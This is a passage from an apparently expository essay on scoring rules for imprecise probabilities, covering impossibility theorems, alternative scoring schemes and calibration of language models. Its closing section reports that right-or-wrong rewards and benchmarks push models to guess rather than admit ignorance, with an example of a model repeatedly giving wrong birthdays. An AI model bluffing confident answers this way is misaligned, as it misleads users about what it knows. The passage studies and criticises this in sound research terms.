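The logarithmic score has the same problem. A sharp report's losses under the two outcomes, a and b, satisfy e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ = 1, and a range again does better than, worse than, or the same as some honest sharp report. This is also true for questions with more than two outcomes, where the losses from sharp reports form a surface instead of a curve.

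### Starting again with a different score

The developers might give up the Brier score and look for a new formula that scores both sharp reports and ranges. Continuity matters for such a formula. A simple version of Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's proof has two steps.

First, no two ranges can have the same loss when the event happens. If two did, one would do at least as well as the other when the event didn't happen, and so at least as well overall. A forecaster who believed the other range would then have no reason to report it.

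Second, any continuous score must give the same loss to at least two different ranges. You can gradually change the range 0.2 to 0.7 into 0.3 to 0.8 by raising the lower end first or the upper end first. Both routes have the same starting loss and the same final loss, and because the score is continuous, the loss on each route passes through every value in between. Some range on one route therefore has the same loss as a different range on the other, which the first step ruled out.

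The underlying problem is that a score uses one number to assess a range's two ends, which can move independently.

To escape the theorem by giving up continuity, a score would have to jump somewhere among any group of neighbouring ranges, even ones that differed by only a millionth, and nobody has a reason to want that. Some jumps may be sensible, since moving from a narrow range to a sharp number might mark a real difference in evidence, but that doesn't justify jumps among all neighbouring ranges. Allowing infinite losses doesn't help either, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's proof already covers scores that give an infinite loss to the vacuous range for being uninformative, or to a forecaster who was certain and wrong.

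### Asking every member of the committee to agree

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reach a similar conclusion with a much shorter argument, because they set a stricter requirement for an honest report. In the theorem above, a forecaster whose committee is divided uses a decision rule to choose the best report. Singh and colleagues require the honest report to have an expected score at least as good as any other report's under *every* member of her credal set, and a better one under at least one member.

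Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is vacuous, spanning every probability from 0 to 1. If a score is to reward her honesty, reporting that range must have an expected score at least as good as any other report's at every probability in it. Since the range includes 0 and 1, the vacuous report must score at least as well as any other whether or not it rains. But then a second forecaster, with a sharp credence of 0.7, can also report the vacuous range and be sure of doing no worse than if she reported 0.7. The score gives her no incentive to be honest, so it is not strictly proper.

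This argument does not use continuity. Singh and colleagues add that even a score that merely never penalizes honesty, in their sense, must give every forecast the same score in a given outcome. Their reasoning leaves an exception for reports of exactly 0 or 1, which such a score could still penalize when they turned out wrong, but this does little to help distinguish a range from a sharp 0.5.

Requiring one report to have the best expected score under every member of a credal set is very demanding. The members assign different probabilities to rain, so it would be surprising if the same report were best under all of them. A forecaster who follows Γ-maximin doesn't need such a report, and the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues is more worrying for her. Singh and colleagues also trace the problem to the differences among the members, and think the forecaster needs to know something about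 how her reader will resolve them.

### Accuracy as the aim of belief

Philosophers have used the same mathematics to ask what people should believe, rather than what they should report. On an *accuracy-first* view, every rule of rational belief comes from the aim of having credences close to the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The Brier score then measures how inaccurate a credence is, and it doesn't have to be tied to any reward or penalty.

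Joyce is a leading defender of both accuracy-first epistemology and imprecise credences, which makes him an awkward case here. He holds that rules of evidence have "no independent normative status" and matter only as means to accuracy. If so, and if thin evidence requires an imprecise credence, then something about accuracy should favour an imprecise credence.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that no single score can reward an honest range. In her example, all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95, and the view she is criticizing requires you to have that whole range as your credence. Suppose we measure accuracy with a number. As a sharp credence in heads goes from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads goes continuously from the lowest possible value to the highest, so some sharp credence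 is exactly as accurate as the range in that case. This sharp credence must also match the range if the coin lands tails. Otherwise one of the two would be less accurate than the other on tails and no more accurate on heads, and Schoenfield assumes that no state made up of probability functions can be worse than another in this way.

So for every imprecise credence in heads, there is a sharp one that is exactly as accurate however the coin lands. Schoenfield combines this with a principle she calls *Permission*: accuracy can't require you to be in a state if, on every acceptable measure of accuracy, some other state is at least as accurate whatever happens. Accuracy therefore never requires an imprecise credence in this case.

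Refusing to measure accuracy with numbers does not avoid the problem. The range from 0.05 to 0.95 treats heads and tails identically, so it should be as accurate if the coin lands heads as if it lands tails. The same is true of a sharp 0.5. If either were more accurate than the other in one case, it would be more accurate in both. The two must therefore be equally accurate or impossible to compare, and either way accuracy provides no reason to prefer the range.

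### Does the result depend on having so few opinions?

Most people who know nothing about a coin have opinions about whether it is biased, as well as about whether it will land heads or tails. This gives at least four possibilities, since the coin may be fair or biased and may land either way. A sharp state that is exactly as accurate as an imprecise one in the first possibility might be more accurate in the second and less accurate in the third, so Schoenfield's numerical argument no longer works.

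In *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, Berger and Das repair the argument by also assuming that the accuracy of a whole state of opinion depends only on its accuracy about each claim separately. Each range then has a sharp number that matches it in accuracy, and together these numbers form a sharp state that is as accurate overall as the imprecise one.

The numbers may not add up to 1, however, and this leads to a stronger result. Berger and Das imagine a four-sided die and a five-sided die, each with a completely unknown bias. Someone who gives the range from 0 to 1 for every side is exactly as accurate as someone who assigns every side some sharp number r, and r must be the same for both dice. The numbers add up to 1 only if r is 1/4 for the four-sided die and 1/5 for the five-sided die, so they must fail to add up to 1 for at least one of the dice.

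A coin and a four-sided die show the problem more clearly. Suppose we add up the Brier losses over all the possible outcomes and count a vacuous range as a credence of 1/2. On the coin, the vacuous believer's total loss is 0.5, the same as that of a sharp believer with a credence of 1/2 in each side. On the die, the vacuous believer's total loss is 1, while a sharp believer with a credence of 1/4 in each side has a loss of only 0.75, whichever side comes up. If the vacuous range counts as 1/4 instead, the two believers do equally well on the die, but on the coin the vacuous believer has a loss of 0.625 and the sharp believer 0.5. Whatever number we choose, the vacuous believer is certain to be less accurate than the sharp one in at least one of the two cases.

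If that is right, accuracy does more than fail to require imprecise credences. It counts against some that seem perfectly reasonable responses to ignorance.

But the extra assumption is much more plausible for sharp credences than for credal sets. Sharp probabilities for each side of a die determine your probability for any combination of sides, but ranges for each side do not determine the range for a combination, just as the ranges for two tosses of the untested coin left out how the tosses were related. Someone who takes credal sets seriously therefore already has a reason to deny that the separate ranges contain everything relevant. Berger and Das consider rejecting the assumption but think it too natural to give up, and they point out that the argument from symmetry does not need it. However, that argument establishes only a tie, and only for states that assign the same range to every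 outcome.

Carr's earlier paper *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that some measures of accuracy do recommend imprecise credences when combined with certain decision rules, although most combinations don't. Such a measure has to break one of the constraints that Schoenfield or Berger and Das impose, so the remaining question is whether that constraint was reasonable.

### Is accuracy the only standard?

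Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler keep imprecise credences and give up strict immodesty. The usual argument for strict immodesty is that someone who expects another set of credences to be more accurate than her own has a reason not to rely on her own, and is rather like someone who says "it's raining, but I don't believe it". They reply that this only shows that she shouldn't regard her own credences as *worse* than others. She can regard other credences as equally good without undermining herself.

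Many measures of accuracy meet this requirement. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add a few further conditions, such as that moving every number in a range closer to the truth makes the range more accurate. They prove that any measure meeting all these conditions treats a range exactly as it treats some sharp number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, for example, a credence of 0 to 1 is as accurate as a credence of 0.5, whatever happens.

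They are content with this because they think accuracy is separate from the quality of evidence. In their example, Alison is a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops. Bill believes it too, but only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Bill's belief about Arthur is just as accurate as Alison's but much less well supported. If imprecision is a response to the state of the evidence, we should expect credences of different widths to be equally accurate.

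The example is convincing as far as it goes, but an accuracy-first philosopher can answer that Bill's method will give him inaccurate credences on other questions. Similarly, the weight of evidence behind a sharp 50% does not affect its accuracy about heads, but it can affect the believer's accuracy about other claims, such as that the coin will land heads twice in a row.

If accuracy is all that matters, and a range and a sharp number are equally good, someone could switch back and forth between them arbitrarily, with no new evidence. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield describe this uncomfortable consequence in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. They propose a different accuracy-based account, on which moving arbitrarily from a sharp credence to an imprecise one is always irrational, but moving in the other direction can be rational.

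The tested coin raises a more serious difficulty for treating accuracy as the only standard. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who knows a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. But if the range from 0.05 to 0.95 is exactly as accurate as 0.5 however the coin lands, then by Permission, accuracy can't require her to have 0.5. Schoenfield concludes that accuracy-first philosophers who want credences to match known chances must deny that imprecise credences are permissible in such cases. Berger and Das suggest instead that a person with this range is making a mistake that accuracy can explain, because almost every number in it conflicts with the known chance. But the range as a whole is still exactly as accurate as 0.5, so they are judging the range by something other than its own accuracy.

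The results therefore seem to count more against treating accuracy as the only standard than against imprecise credences. They show that no one can consistently hold all of Joyce's views without giving up one of the assumptions about how to measure accuracy. Schoenfield likewise concludes that if thin evidence permits or requires imprecise credences, then rationality involves more than pursuing accuracy.

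Defenders of imprecise credences can't say that an imprecise credence in heads gets anyone closer to the truth about heads, so they have to rely on the principle that a credence should be no more definite than the evidence. A range is useful to somebody who wants to know the worst case, but that is a practical benefit, not a gain in accuracy, and someone with a sharp credence could also provide it by describing her evidence.

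The theorem applies to developers of a forecasting system however philosophers settle this question. Even if developers are convinced that evidence matters for its own sake, a score that depends only on the report and the outcome leaves the evidence out. If such a score is continuous, training the system to minimize it can't make an honest range the only best report. To do that, developers have to give up one of the theorem's assumptions, for instance by grading the two ends of a range in order of priority or by adding a random element to the score. Researchers have proved similar limits on training a model to learn its own second-order uncertainty.

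## Scoring schemes that give up one of the theorem's assumptions

The stallholder's forecasting system has a credence in rain of 0.2 to 0.7, and its developers still want it to report that range. No score can make that range the uniquely best report if the score is continuous, is a single number, and depends only on the report and the weather. The developers can drop any of these three conditions or change what they expect of the forecaster, and researchers have tried most of the options.

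### Grading the two ends in order

Seidenfeld and colleagues drop the single number. They grade the lower end of a range with a *lower Brier score* and the upper end with an *upper Brier score*. For a report of r to s, the penalties are:

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Brier score | (1 − r)² | 1 + r² |
| Upper Brier score | 1 + (1 − s)² | s² |

Each is the ordinary Brier score with an extra penalty of 1 in one of the two outcomes. The penalty is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so it doesn't change which report is best for someone with a sharp credence. It does affect a forecaster who follows Γ-maximin, which means picking the report with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Under the ordinary Brier score, a Γ-maximin forecaster with a credence of 0.2 to 0.7 reports a sharp 0.5, because that guarantees a loss of 0.25 and every other number has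 a higher expected loss at one end of her range.

The extra penalty changes what she has to fear. If the event has probability p, her expected lower Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)(1 + r²) = 1 + r² − 2pr

For any report r above 0, this expected loss falls as p rises, so her worst case is her lower probability. With a lower probability of 0.2, her worst expected loss is 1 + r² − 0.4r, or 0.96 + (r − 0.2)², which is smallest if she reports 0.2. The expected upper Brier score, s² + 2p(1 − s), rises with p, so her worst case is her upper probability of 0.7. Her worst expected loss is then 0.91 + (s − 0.7)², which is smallest if she reports 0.7.

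Each score therefore gets a forecaster to report one end of her range honestly, but the sum of the two scores does not get her to report both. If her credence is vacuous, her total loss is 2 when she honestly reports 0 to 1, whether or not the event happens, and only 1.5 when she reports a sharp 0.5. The stallholder's system would also report 0.5. The two scores work separately because each has its own worst case, at opposite ends of the credence. The total has only one worst case, and she can guard against it by reporting two ends that add up to 1. Of these reports, 0.5 for both ends has the smallest loss.

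Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore rank the two scores. The forecaster finds the reports with the best lower score, then uses the upper score only to choose among them. They call this a *lexicographic* score because a dictionary also sorts words by the first letter and then by the second. The lower score doesn't depend on the upper end of the interval, so she first chooses 0.2 as the lower end and then 0.7 as the upper end. Ranking the upper score first leads to the same report.

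The developers can't replace the ranking with a weighted sum, even one that gives the upper score a small weight. If they add a hundredth of the upper score to the lower score, the result is a single number again, and the system's best report is a sharp 0.2. The lower score makes up nearly all of the total, so the worst case is a 0.2 probability of rain, and at that probability the best upper end is also 0.2. The ranking therefore can't be used in a contract that pays forecasters in money, or in a training procedure that minimizes one number.

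The scheme also depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that it works for Γ-maximin, and for a rule of Levi's that uses Γ-maximin to choose among the E-admissible reports. The same formulas show what other forecasters would report if their credence were 0.2 to 0.7 and they applied their rule to each score in turn:

| Forecaster's decision rule | Lower end | Upper end |
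|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| E-admissibility alone | anything from 0.2 to 0.7 | anything from 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.8 on the worst case | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A reader who receives a report of 0.3 to 0.6 can't tell whether it comes from a very cautious forecaster with that credence or a slightly bolder one with a wider credence.

### Letting a range tie with a sharp number

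Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler replace strict immodesty with *mild immodesty*: a rational person's own belief must be reasonable by her own lights, but it need not be the only one that is. In their example, Jules gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Jim gives it 0.901. Strict immodesty implies that each must regard the other's credence as irrational, which they think is too demanding. (A defender of the Brier score can answer that Jules only has to expect Jim's loss to be a millionth higher than his own.)

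They also think philosophers borrowed strict immodesty from the study of elicitation. An experimenter who wants honest answers has a good reason to use a strictly proper score, but that gives a believer no reason to think her credence is the only rational one.

Mild immodesty alone permits some silly measures of accuracy, including one that gives every belief a score of 7. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler therefore add three conditions:

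- If every number in one range is closer to the truth than every number in another, the first range is more accurate.
- Adding numbers that are further from the truth than those already in a range can't make it more accurate.
- Adding numbers that are closer to the truth can't make it less accurate.

These conditions imply that every range has the same loss as some sharp number inside it, whether or not it rains. If it rains, the range's loss lies between the losses of its two ends, so by continuity some sharp number x in the range has the same loss as the range. Likewise, some sharp number y in the range has the same loss as the range if it stays dry. If x and y were different, a number between them would have either a lower loss than the range in both outcomes or a higher loss in both. The belief with the higher loss would then be irrational even for someone who held it, which mild immodesty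 forbids. So x and y are the same number.

If that number is the midpoint, the system gets the same penalty for reporting 0.2 to 0.7 as for reporting a sharp 0.45. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler admit that such a measure is useless to an experimenter who wants to find out what people believe. That is a little harsh for developers' purposes, because the score won't discourage a system from reporting honest ranges if it already does so for some other reason. But it also won't correct a system that reports 0 to 0.9 when its credence is a sharp 0.45.

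### Scores that favour ranges

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, argues that the impossibility results should not put people off developing scores for imprecise credences. The scores in this programme balance two aims. A range avoids error if it includes a number close to the truth, and it seeks truth if it excludes numbers far from the truth. The simplest formula is

loss = α × (loss of the most accurate number in the range) + (1 − α) × (loss of the least accurate number)

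where α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of avoiding error. This is the Hurwicz rule again, applied to the numbers in a range instead of the expected values of an option. The underlying thought is that a sharp credence is too risky a bet when the evidence is unspecific.

With the Brier score and an α of 0.75, the losses for a coin are:

| Report for heads | Loss, however the coin lands |
|---|---|
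| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 |

Under this score, someone who has never seen the coin tossed and follows Γ-maximin does best to report an imprecise credence, 0.25 to 0.75. But the same report is best for someone who has tossed the coin ten thousand times and knows that it is fair. Her expected loss is also 0.1875 for the range and 0.25 for a sharp 0.5, and no other report does better than the range. The formula therefore gives up strict immodesty even for well-informed people with sharp credences. Getting a sharp 0.5 for the tested coin would require a separate rule that credences must match known chances. Konek offers the formula only as a simplification, and a subtler score might do better.

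In *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, Konek (2023) scores the set of gambles a person judges desirable, which is richer than a range of probabilities. A *gamble* is an uncertain payoff, such as winning £5 if it rains and losing £1 if it stays dry. Someone with a credence of 0.2 to 0.7 in rain judges this gamble desirable, because its expected value is positive at every probability in her range. She doesn't judge an even £1 bet on rain desirable, because its expected value is −60p at 0.2, nor does she judge an even bet against rain desirable.

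Her judgements can turn out wrong in two ways. If it stays dry, the £5 gamble she judged desirable loses money. If it rains, the even bet on rain would have made money, but she did not judge it desirable. Widening her range makes the first error less common and the second more common, and Konek's scores average the two.

Konek aims to show that for every coherent set of such judgements, there is a score on which that set is admissible, meaning roughly that no rival scores better in every possible outcome. Every other set admissible on that score must also be coherent. The 2023 paper makes progress towards a proof. Success would help to defend imprecise credences as rational, but it wouldn't give the developers what they need, because they have to choose one score before they know the system's credence, and Konek's result would supply a score to suit each credence. A credence can also be admissible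 without being the only best report.

### Other standards of accuracy

Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* assesses credences by their closeness to chance instead of truth, so a credence in rain is accurate if it is close to the chance of rain, rather than to 1 if it rains or 0 if it doesn't. With a suitable accuracy measure and decision rule, a person's credence should cover the chances that her evidence leaves open, as the chance grounding thesis requires. This approach gives up extensionality, because the score depends on more than the report and the outcome. Nobody can look up the chance of rain after the event, so developers could grade forecasts this way only for simulated events whose chances they had set themselves.

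The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein attributes imprecision to a person's values. There are many reasonable ways to balance believing truths against avoiding errors, and he thinks a rational person need not have settled on one. Different balances can recommend different credences, so her credence may be unsettled too. This gives up the assumption that accuracy is measured by a single number, since she has no single measure of accuracy. It also seems to misidentify the source of imprecision, because a person with firm values could have a sharp credence about the stranger's bag even though her evidence about it is as thin as anyone's. And developers who have chosen a score for their system have already settled how to balance truth against error, which Levinstein leaves open.

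Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield judge a credence by the guesses it permits. Suppose a person has to guess which will happen, rain tomorrow or the draw of a black ball from an urn with 30 black balls out of 100. She must guess rain if her credence in rain is a sharp 0.45, but she may guess either if she has an imprecise credence of 0.2 to 0.7.

This explains why they allow a person to sharpen her credence arbitrarily but not to widen it. Someone with a sharp 0.45 expects a guess of rain to be right 45% of the time and a guess of black only 30% of the time, so she has a reason not to adopt a state that permits guessing black. Someone with a credence of 0.2 to 0.7 who switches to 0.45 will only make guesses that she was already free to make. (They call arbitrary widening "dilating", but it involves no new evidence. In the dilation of White's coin, an observation does the widening.)

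Under this approach, the accuracy of an imprecise state depends on which guesses the person happens to make, so the state doesn't have a single score for each outcome. The approach favours sharpness as a way to find out what someone believes. A person with an imprecise credence does nothing wrong if she guesses exactly as someone with a sharp 0.45 would, and we then can't learn anything about her range from her guesses.

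### Letting the user draw the rule

Singh and colleagues include the person who will use the forecast in the scoring scheme. She pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever she earns by acting on the report. Before the forecaster reports, she also announces a rule for combining evaluations when the probability functions in a credal set disagree. The forecaster applies this rule to its own credal set to decide which report is best.

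If the stallholder announces a single rule, an honest report is one of the system's best options but not the only one. Under Γ-maximin, she rents out her pitch whether the system honestly reports 0.2 to 0.7 or instead reports 0.3 to 0.65, and the system receives the same payment. If she announces that she will weight the two ends equally, she will act on their midpoint, 0.45, so the system can report a sharp 0.45 instead.

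So the user announces a random mix of rules and draws one after she has the report. For a yes-or-no question, she can draw a weight λ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and act on λ times the lower end plus (1 − λ) times the upper end. Suppose the system reports r to s and its payment depends on the Brier score of the number she acts on. The system applies the same weight to its own credence, so for each draw it treats the probability of rain as 0.2λ + 0.7(1 − λ). Its expected penalty is then higher than it needs to be by the square of the gap between that probability and the number the user acts on. Averaged over all the draws, this excess is

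(a² + ab + b²) / 3, where a = r − 0.2 and b = s − 0.7

The excess is zero only if both ends are reported honestly. A sharp 0.45 has an excess of about 0.021. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a credence of 0.4 to 0.6. A sharp 0.5 did as well as the honest range when the two ends always had equal weight, but the honest range alone did best when the weight was random.

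The user's decision has to be fine-grained enough that each probability leads to a different action. The stallholder's decision is too coarse. With any fixed weight, she stocks umbrellas if the resulting number is above 0.5 and ice cream if it is below, so many different ranges would earn the system the same amount.

For a yes-or-no question, it matters little whether the scheme elicits a set or a family of sharp forecasts, because a range and the family contain the same information. The scheme could be said to elicit the family, since each weight turns the range into one probability, and the system maximizes its expected payment for that weight by making this the probability it would itself use. Singh and colleagues call such rules "dictatorships" for this reason.

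A more serious problem is what the system has to assume about the draw. It must treat rain as having a probability of 0.2 if the user draws a weight of 1, and 0.7 if she draws a weight of 0, even though her draw has no influence on the weather. If the system's opinion about rain doesn't depend on the draw, the calculation comes out differently. The average penalty for reporting a range with midpoint m and width w is

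(o − m)² + w²/12

where o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A sharp report of m has a penalty of only (o − m)². The system therefore does better on average by reporting 0.45 than by reporting 0.2 to 0.7, by 0.25/12 or about 0.021, whether or not it rains. Once we average over the draws, the score is an ordinary number and the theorem applies to it. The assumption that goes is admissibility, because the honest forecaster has to prefer a report that does worse on average in both outcomes.

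Singh and colleagues argue that forecasters can't resolve their own indecision and need the user's help. That reasonably describes a system that works for the stallholder and compares reports by her standards. But such a system is honest because it uses her rule to resolve its indecision, and a score can't make it do that.

### Scoring a set against a data model

*Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) argues that evaluating an imprecise forecast requires specifying where the data come from and what decision the forecast is for. The *data model* is a set of probabilities that generate the data, as when coins with different biases are tossed or records come from regions with different climates. The forecaster gives the user a set of probabilities, and the user chooses an action by Γ-maximin. The forecaster's score is the user's largest expected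 loss across the probabilities in the data model.

Under this scheme, reporting the data model's own set is always optimal, but other reports sometimes do equally well, so the scheme also gives up strict immodesty. If the set is 0.2 to 0.7 and the user's loss is the Brier score, a sharp 0.5 is just as good, because a user who received the range would act on 0.5 anyway. Fröhlich and Williamson show that, under a condition on the user's choices, some sharp forecast is always optimal. That forecast is the probability in the set that makes the user's task hardest.

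Ranges become useful when the forecaster doesn't know what decision the user faces. A report of 0.5 might lead the stallholder to stock umbrellas, which would earn her only £20 on average if the true probability of rain were 0.2. A report of 0.2 to 0.7 leads her to rent out the pitch for £40. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any report other than the right set, there is some decision problem in which the right set does strictly better. This is the best argument for ranges from any of these schemes, but the result doesn't give developers a single score. If they average over many users' problems, they get one number, and the theorem applies if that number changes continuously with the report.

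Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration for sets by an analogy with insurance. The forecaster insures the user's losses for a premium equal to the highest expected loss under any probability in the reported set. The forecaster is calibrated if this premium exactly covers the losses in the long run, under the least favourable probability in the data model.

With sharp forecasts and a single data-generating probability, the forecast with the best score is also calibrated. With sets, the two goals can come apart. Suppose a forecaster must use the same forecasts on the coast and inland, and can see only whether a day is settled or unsettled. It rains on half of all unsettled days in both places. On settled days, it rains 10% of the time on the coast and 15% inland. Half of the days are unsettled on the coast, but only a tenth are inland. The forecaster reports 0.5 on unsettled days and has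 to choose a report for settled ones:

| Report on settled days | Average Brier loss, coast | Average Brier loss, inland | Premium per day, inland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.142 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.171 | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The sharp 0.1 has the best score, because the average loss on the coast is at least 0.170 even with the right probabilities. But inland it implies an average loss of 0.106, while users there actually lose 0.142. The range covers their losses exactly, but its score is slightly worse because a cautious user given the range acts on 0.15 in both places.

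Fröhlich and Williamson found a similar trade-off when they trained models on census data to predict whether a person had a job, treating the 50 US states as the groups. One forecaster reported a set of predictions, one from each state's own model. On one of the four loss measures, its loss in the worst state was 0.127, compared with 0.105 for the best sharp forecaster. But it hardly ever underestimated the losses users would face, while the sharp forecasters sometimes underestimated them badly.

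### Why a coverage test never catches a vacuous range

A coverage test checks whether the observed frequency of an event falls inside the reported range. If it rains on 55 of the 100 days for which the stallholder's system reported 0.2 to 0.7, the system passes. It would also have passed if it had reported 0 to 1 every day, however often it rained.

Fröhlich and Williamson prove the corresponding result for a one-sided version of their test, which requires the premium to cover the losses. They favour this version because underestimating losses is usually more dangerous than overestimating them. Any report that contains the right set passes the one-sided test, so a vacuous report always passes.

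Even the exact version can fail to detect a vacuous report. Under the Brier score, a cautious user who is told 0 to 1 acts on 0.5 and loses 0.25 whatever happens, which is exactly the loss the report predicts. A different decision problem would show that the report is too pessimistic. If the stallholder couldn't rent out her pitch, a report of 0 to 1 would imply that neither stock was sure to earn her anything on average, but she would regularly earn something.

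A score can penalize a vacuous report where a coverage test doesn't. On settled days, a vacuous report leads the user to act on 0.5, which gives her a Brier loss of 0.25, while the honest range would have kept her expected loss to 0.1275 or less. But if the right range is 0.2 to 0.7, the honest report also leads her to act on 0.5, so both reports get the same Brier score.

All these comparisons also assume that somebody knows the right set or has enough data to estimate it. Fröhlich and Williamson's sets describe chances that actually vary from one region to another, and they leave open how to account for a forecaster's ignorance as well. The untested coin has a single bias that nobody knows. Tossing it many times would reveal the bias, but not whether 0 to 1 was the honest report before the first toss.

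## What training on scored single numbers teaches a language model

Developers train language models on objectives that are simpler than any of these schemes and don't require the model to give a range. Some score the probability the model assigns to the next token, some score whether an answer is right or wrong, and some recent ones add a Brier score for the model's stated confidence.

### Predicting the next token

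Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. At each step, the model's penalty is the logarithmic score for the token that came next, so it gets the lowest average penalty by matching the frequencies in the text. If half the documents that begin a certain way continue with "heads" and half with "tails", the average penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives each a probability of 0.5.

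Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare the total probability a model gives to all outputs above some probability threshold with those outputs' share of the training text. If the two differ, scaling those outputs' probabilities up or down would lower the loss that training minimizes. A match at one threshold is weaker than full calibration, but the argument fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

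A calibrated model can still write many falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365, and any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model with complete information about a fair lottery over 365 dates would give the same flat distribution, so the distribution alone doesn't show whether a model lacks information.

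A model does predict some text better if it distinguishes the two cases. If a document reports two tosses of the same coin, the model has to predict the second toss after reading the first. Heads follows heads half the time with fair coins, and two thirds of the time if the coins' biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Training on log loss can therefore teach a model how resilient a probability should be to new evidence, though the coin experiments of Li and colleagues suggest that models learn this unevenly.

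Log loss does much less to calibrate the confidence that a model puts into words. When a document contains the phrase "I'm 70% sure", log loss rewards the model for predicting that the author would write "70%", whether or not the author judged probabilities well.

### Right-or-wrong grading

After pretraining, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, which assigns a reward to each answer the model produces and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then gets 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

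Benchmarks also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

They propose putting a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

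p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and a model that is 80% sure should decline to answer.

This would probably reduce bluffing, but "I don't know" would then mean only that the model's probability is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, a model should refuse to call the next toss of the tested coin as well as the untested one.

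### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence q after each answer and rewarded it for both:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

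The reward needs both parts. Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would bring this problem back. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

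Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers varied whether these included both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets. *Calibration error* here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

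| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Brier score, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration error in the middle row is what the model would get by claiming certainty every time, since 37% of its HotpotQA answers were wrong. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated that error with little loss of accuracy. On mathematics, with 15,000 training problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

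The reward affected calibration more than prompting did. Asking the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning.

These are large improvements in calibration, but the model did not become very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If it had stated 62% every time, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.235, not much worse than the 0.21 it achieved.

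*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward, correctness minus the Brier score. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based only on the Brier score with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy does not distinguish the two coins either, because every coin with a 50% probability of heads has the same entropy.

### Why only the average chance matters

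Suppose an event has an unknown chance θ, and m is the average of the values θ might have, weighted by how probable they are. If the chance is θ, a report of x has an expected Brier loss of θ(1 − x)² + (1 − θ)x², which is x² − 2θx + θ. Averaging over θ just replaces θ with m:

expected loss = x² − 2mx + m = (x − m)² + m(1 − m)

The best report is m, however widely the possible chances spread around it. Both coins have an average chance of 0.5, so for each the best report is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.25. The logarithmic score gives the same best report, because the expected value of any score for a single outcome depends on θ only through its average.

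Machine learning researchers call uncertainty that comes from randomness *aleatoric* and uncertainty that comes from not knowing the probability *epistemic*. The term m(1 − m) is the sum of the aleatoric part, which is the average of θ(1 − θ), and the epistemic part, which is the variance of θ.

| What the forecaster believes about the coin | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total expected loss |
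|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.250 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Every bias is equally likely | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
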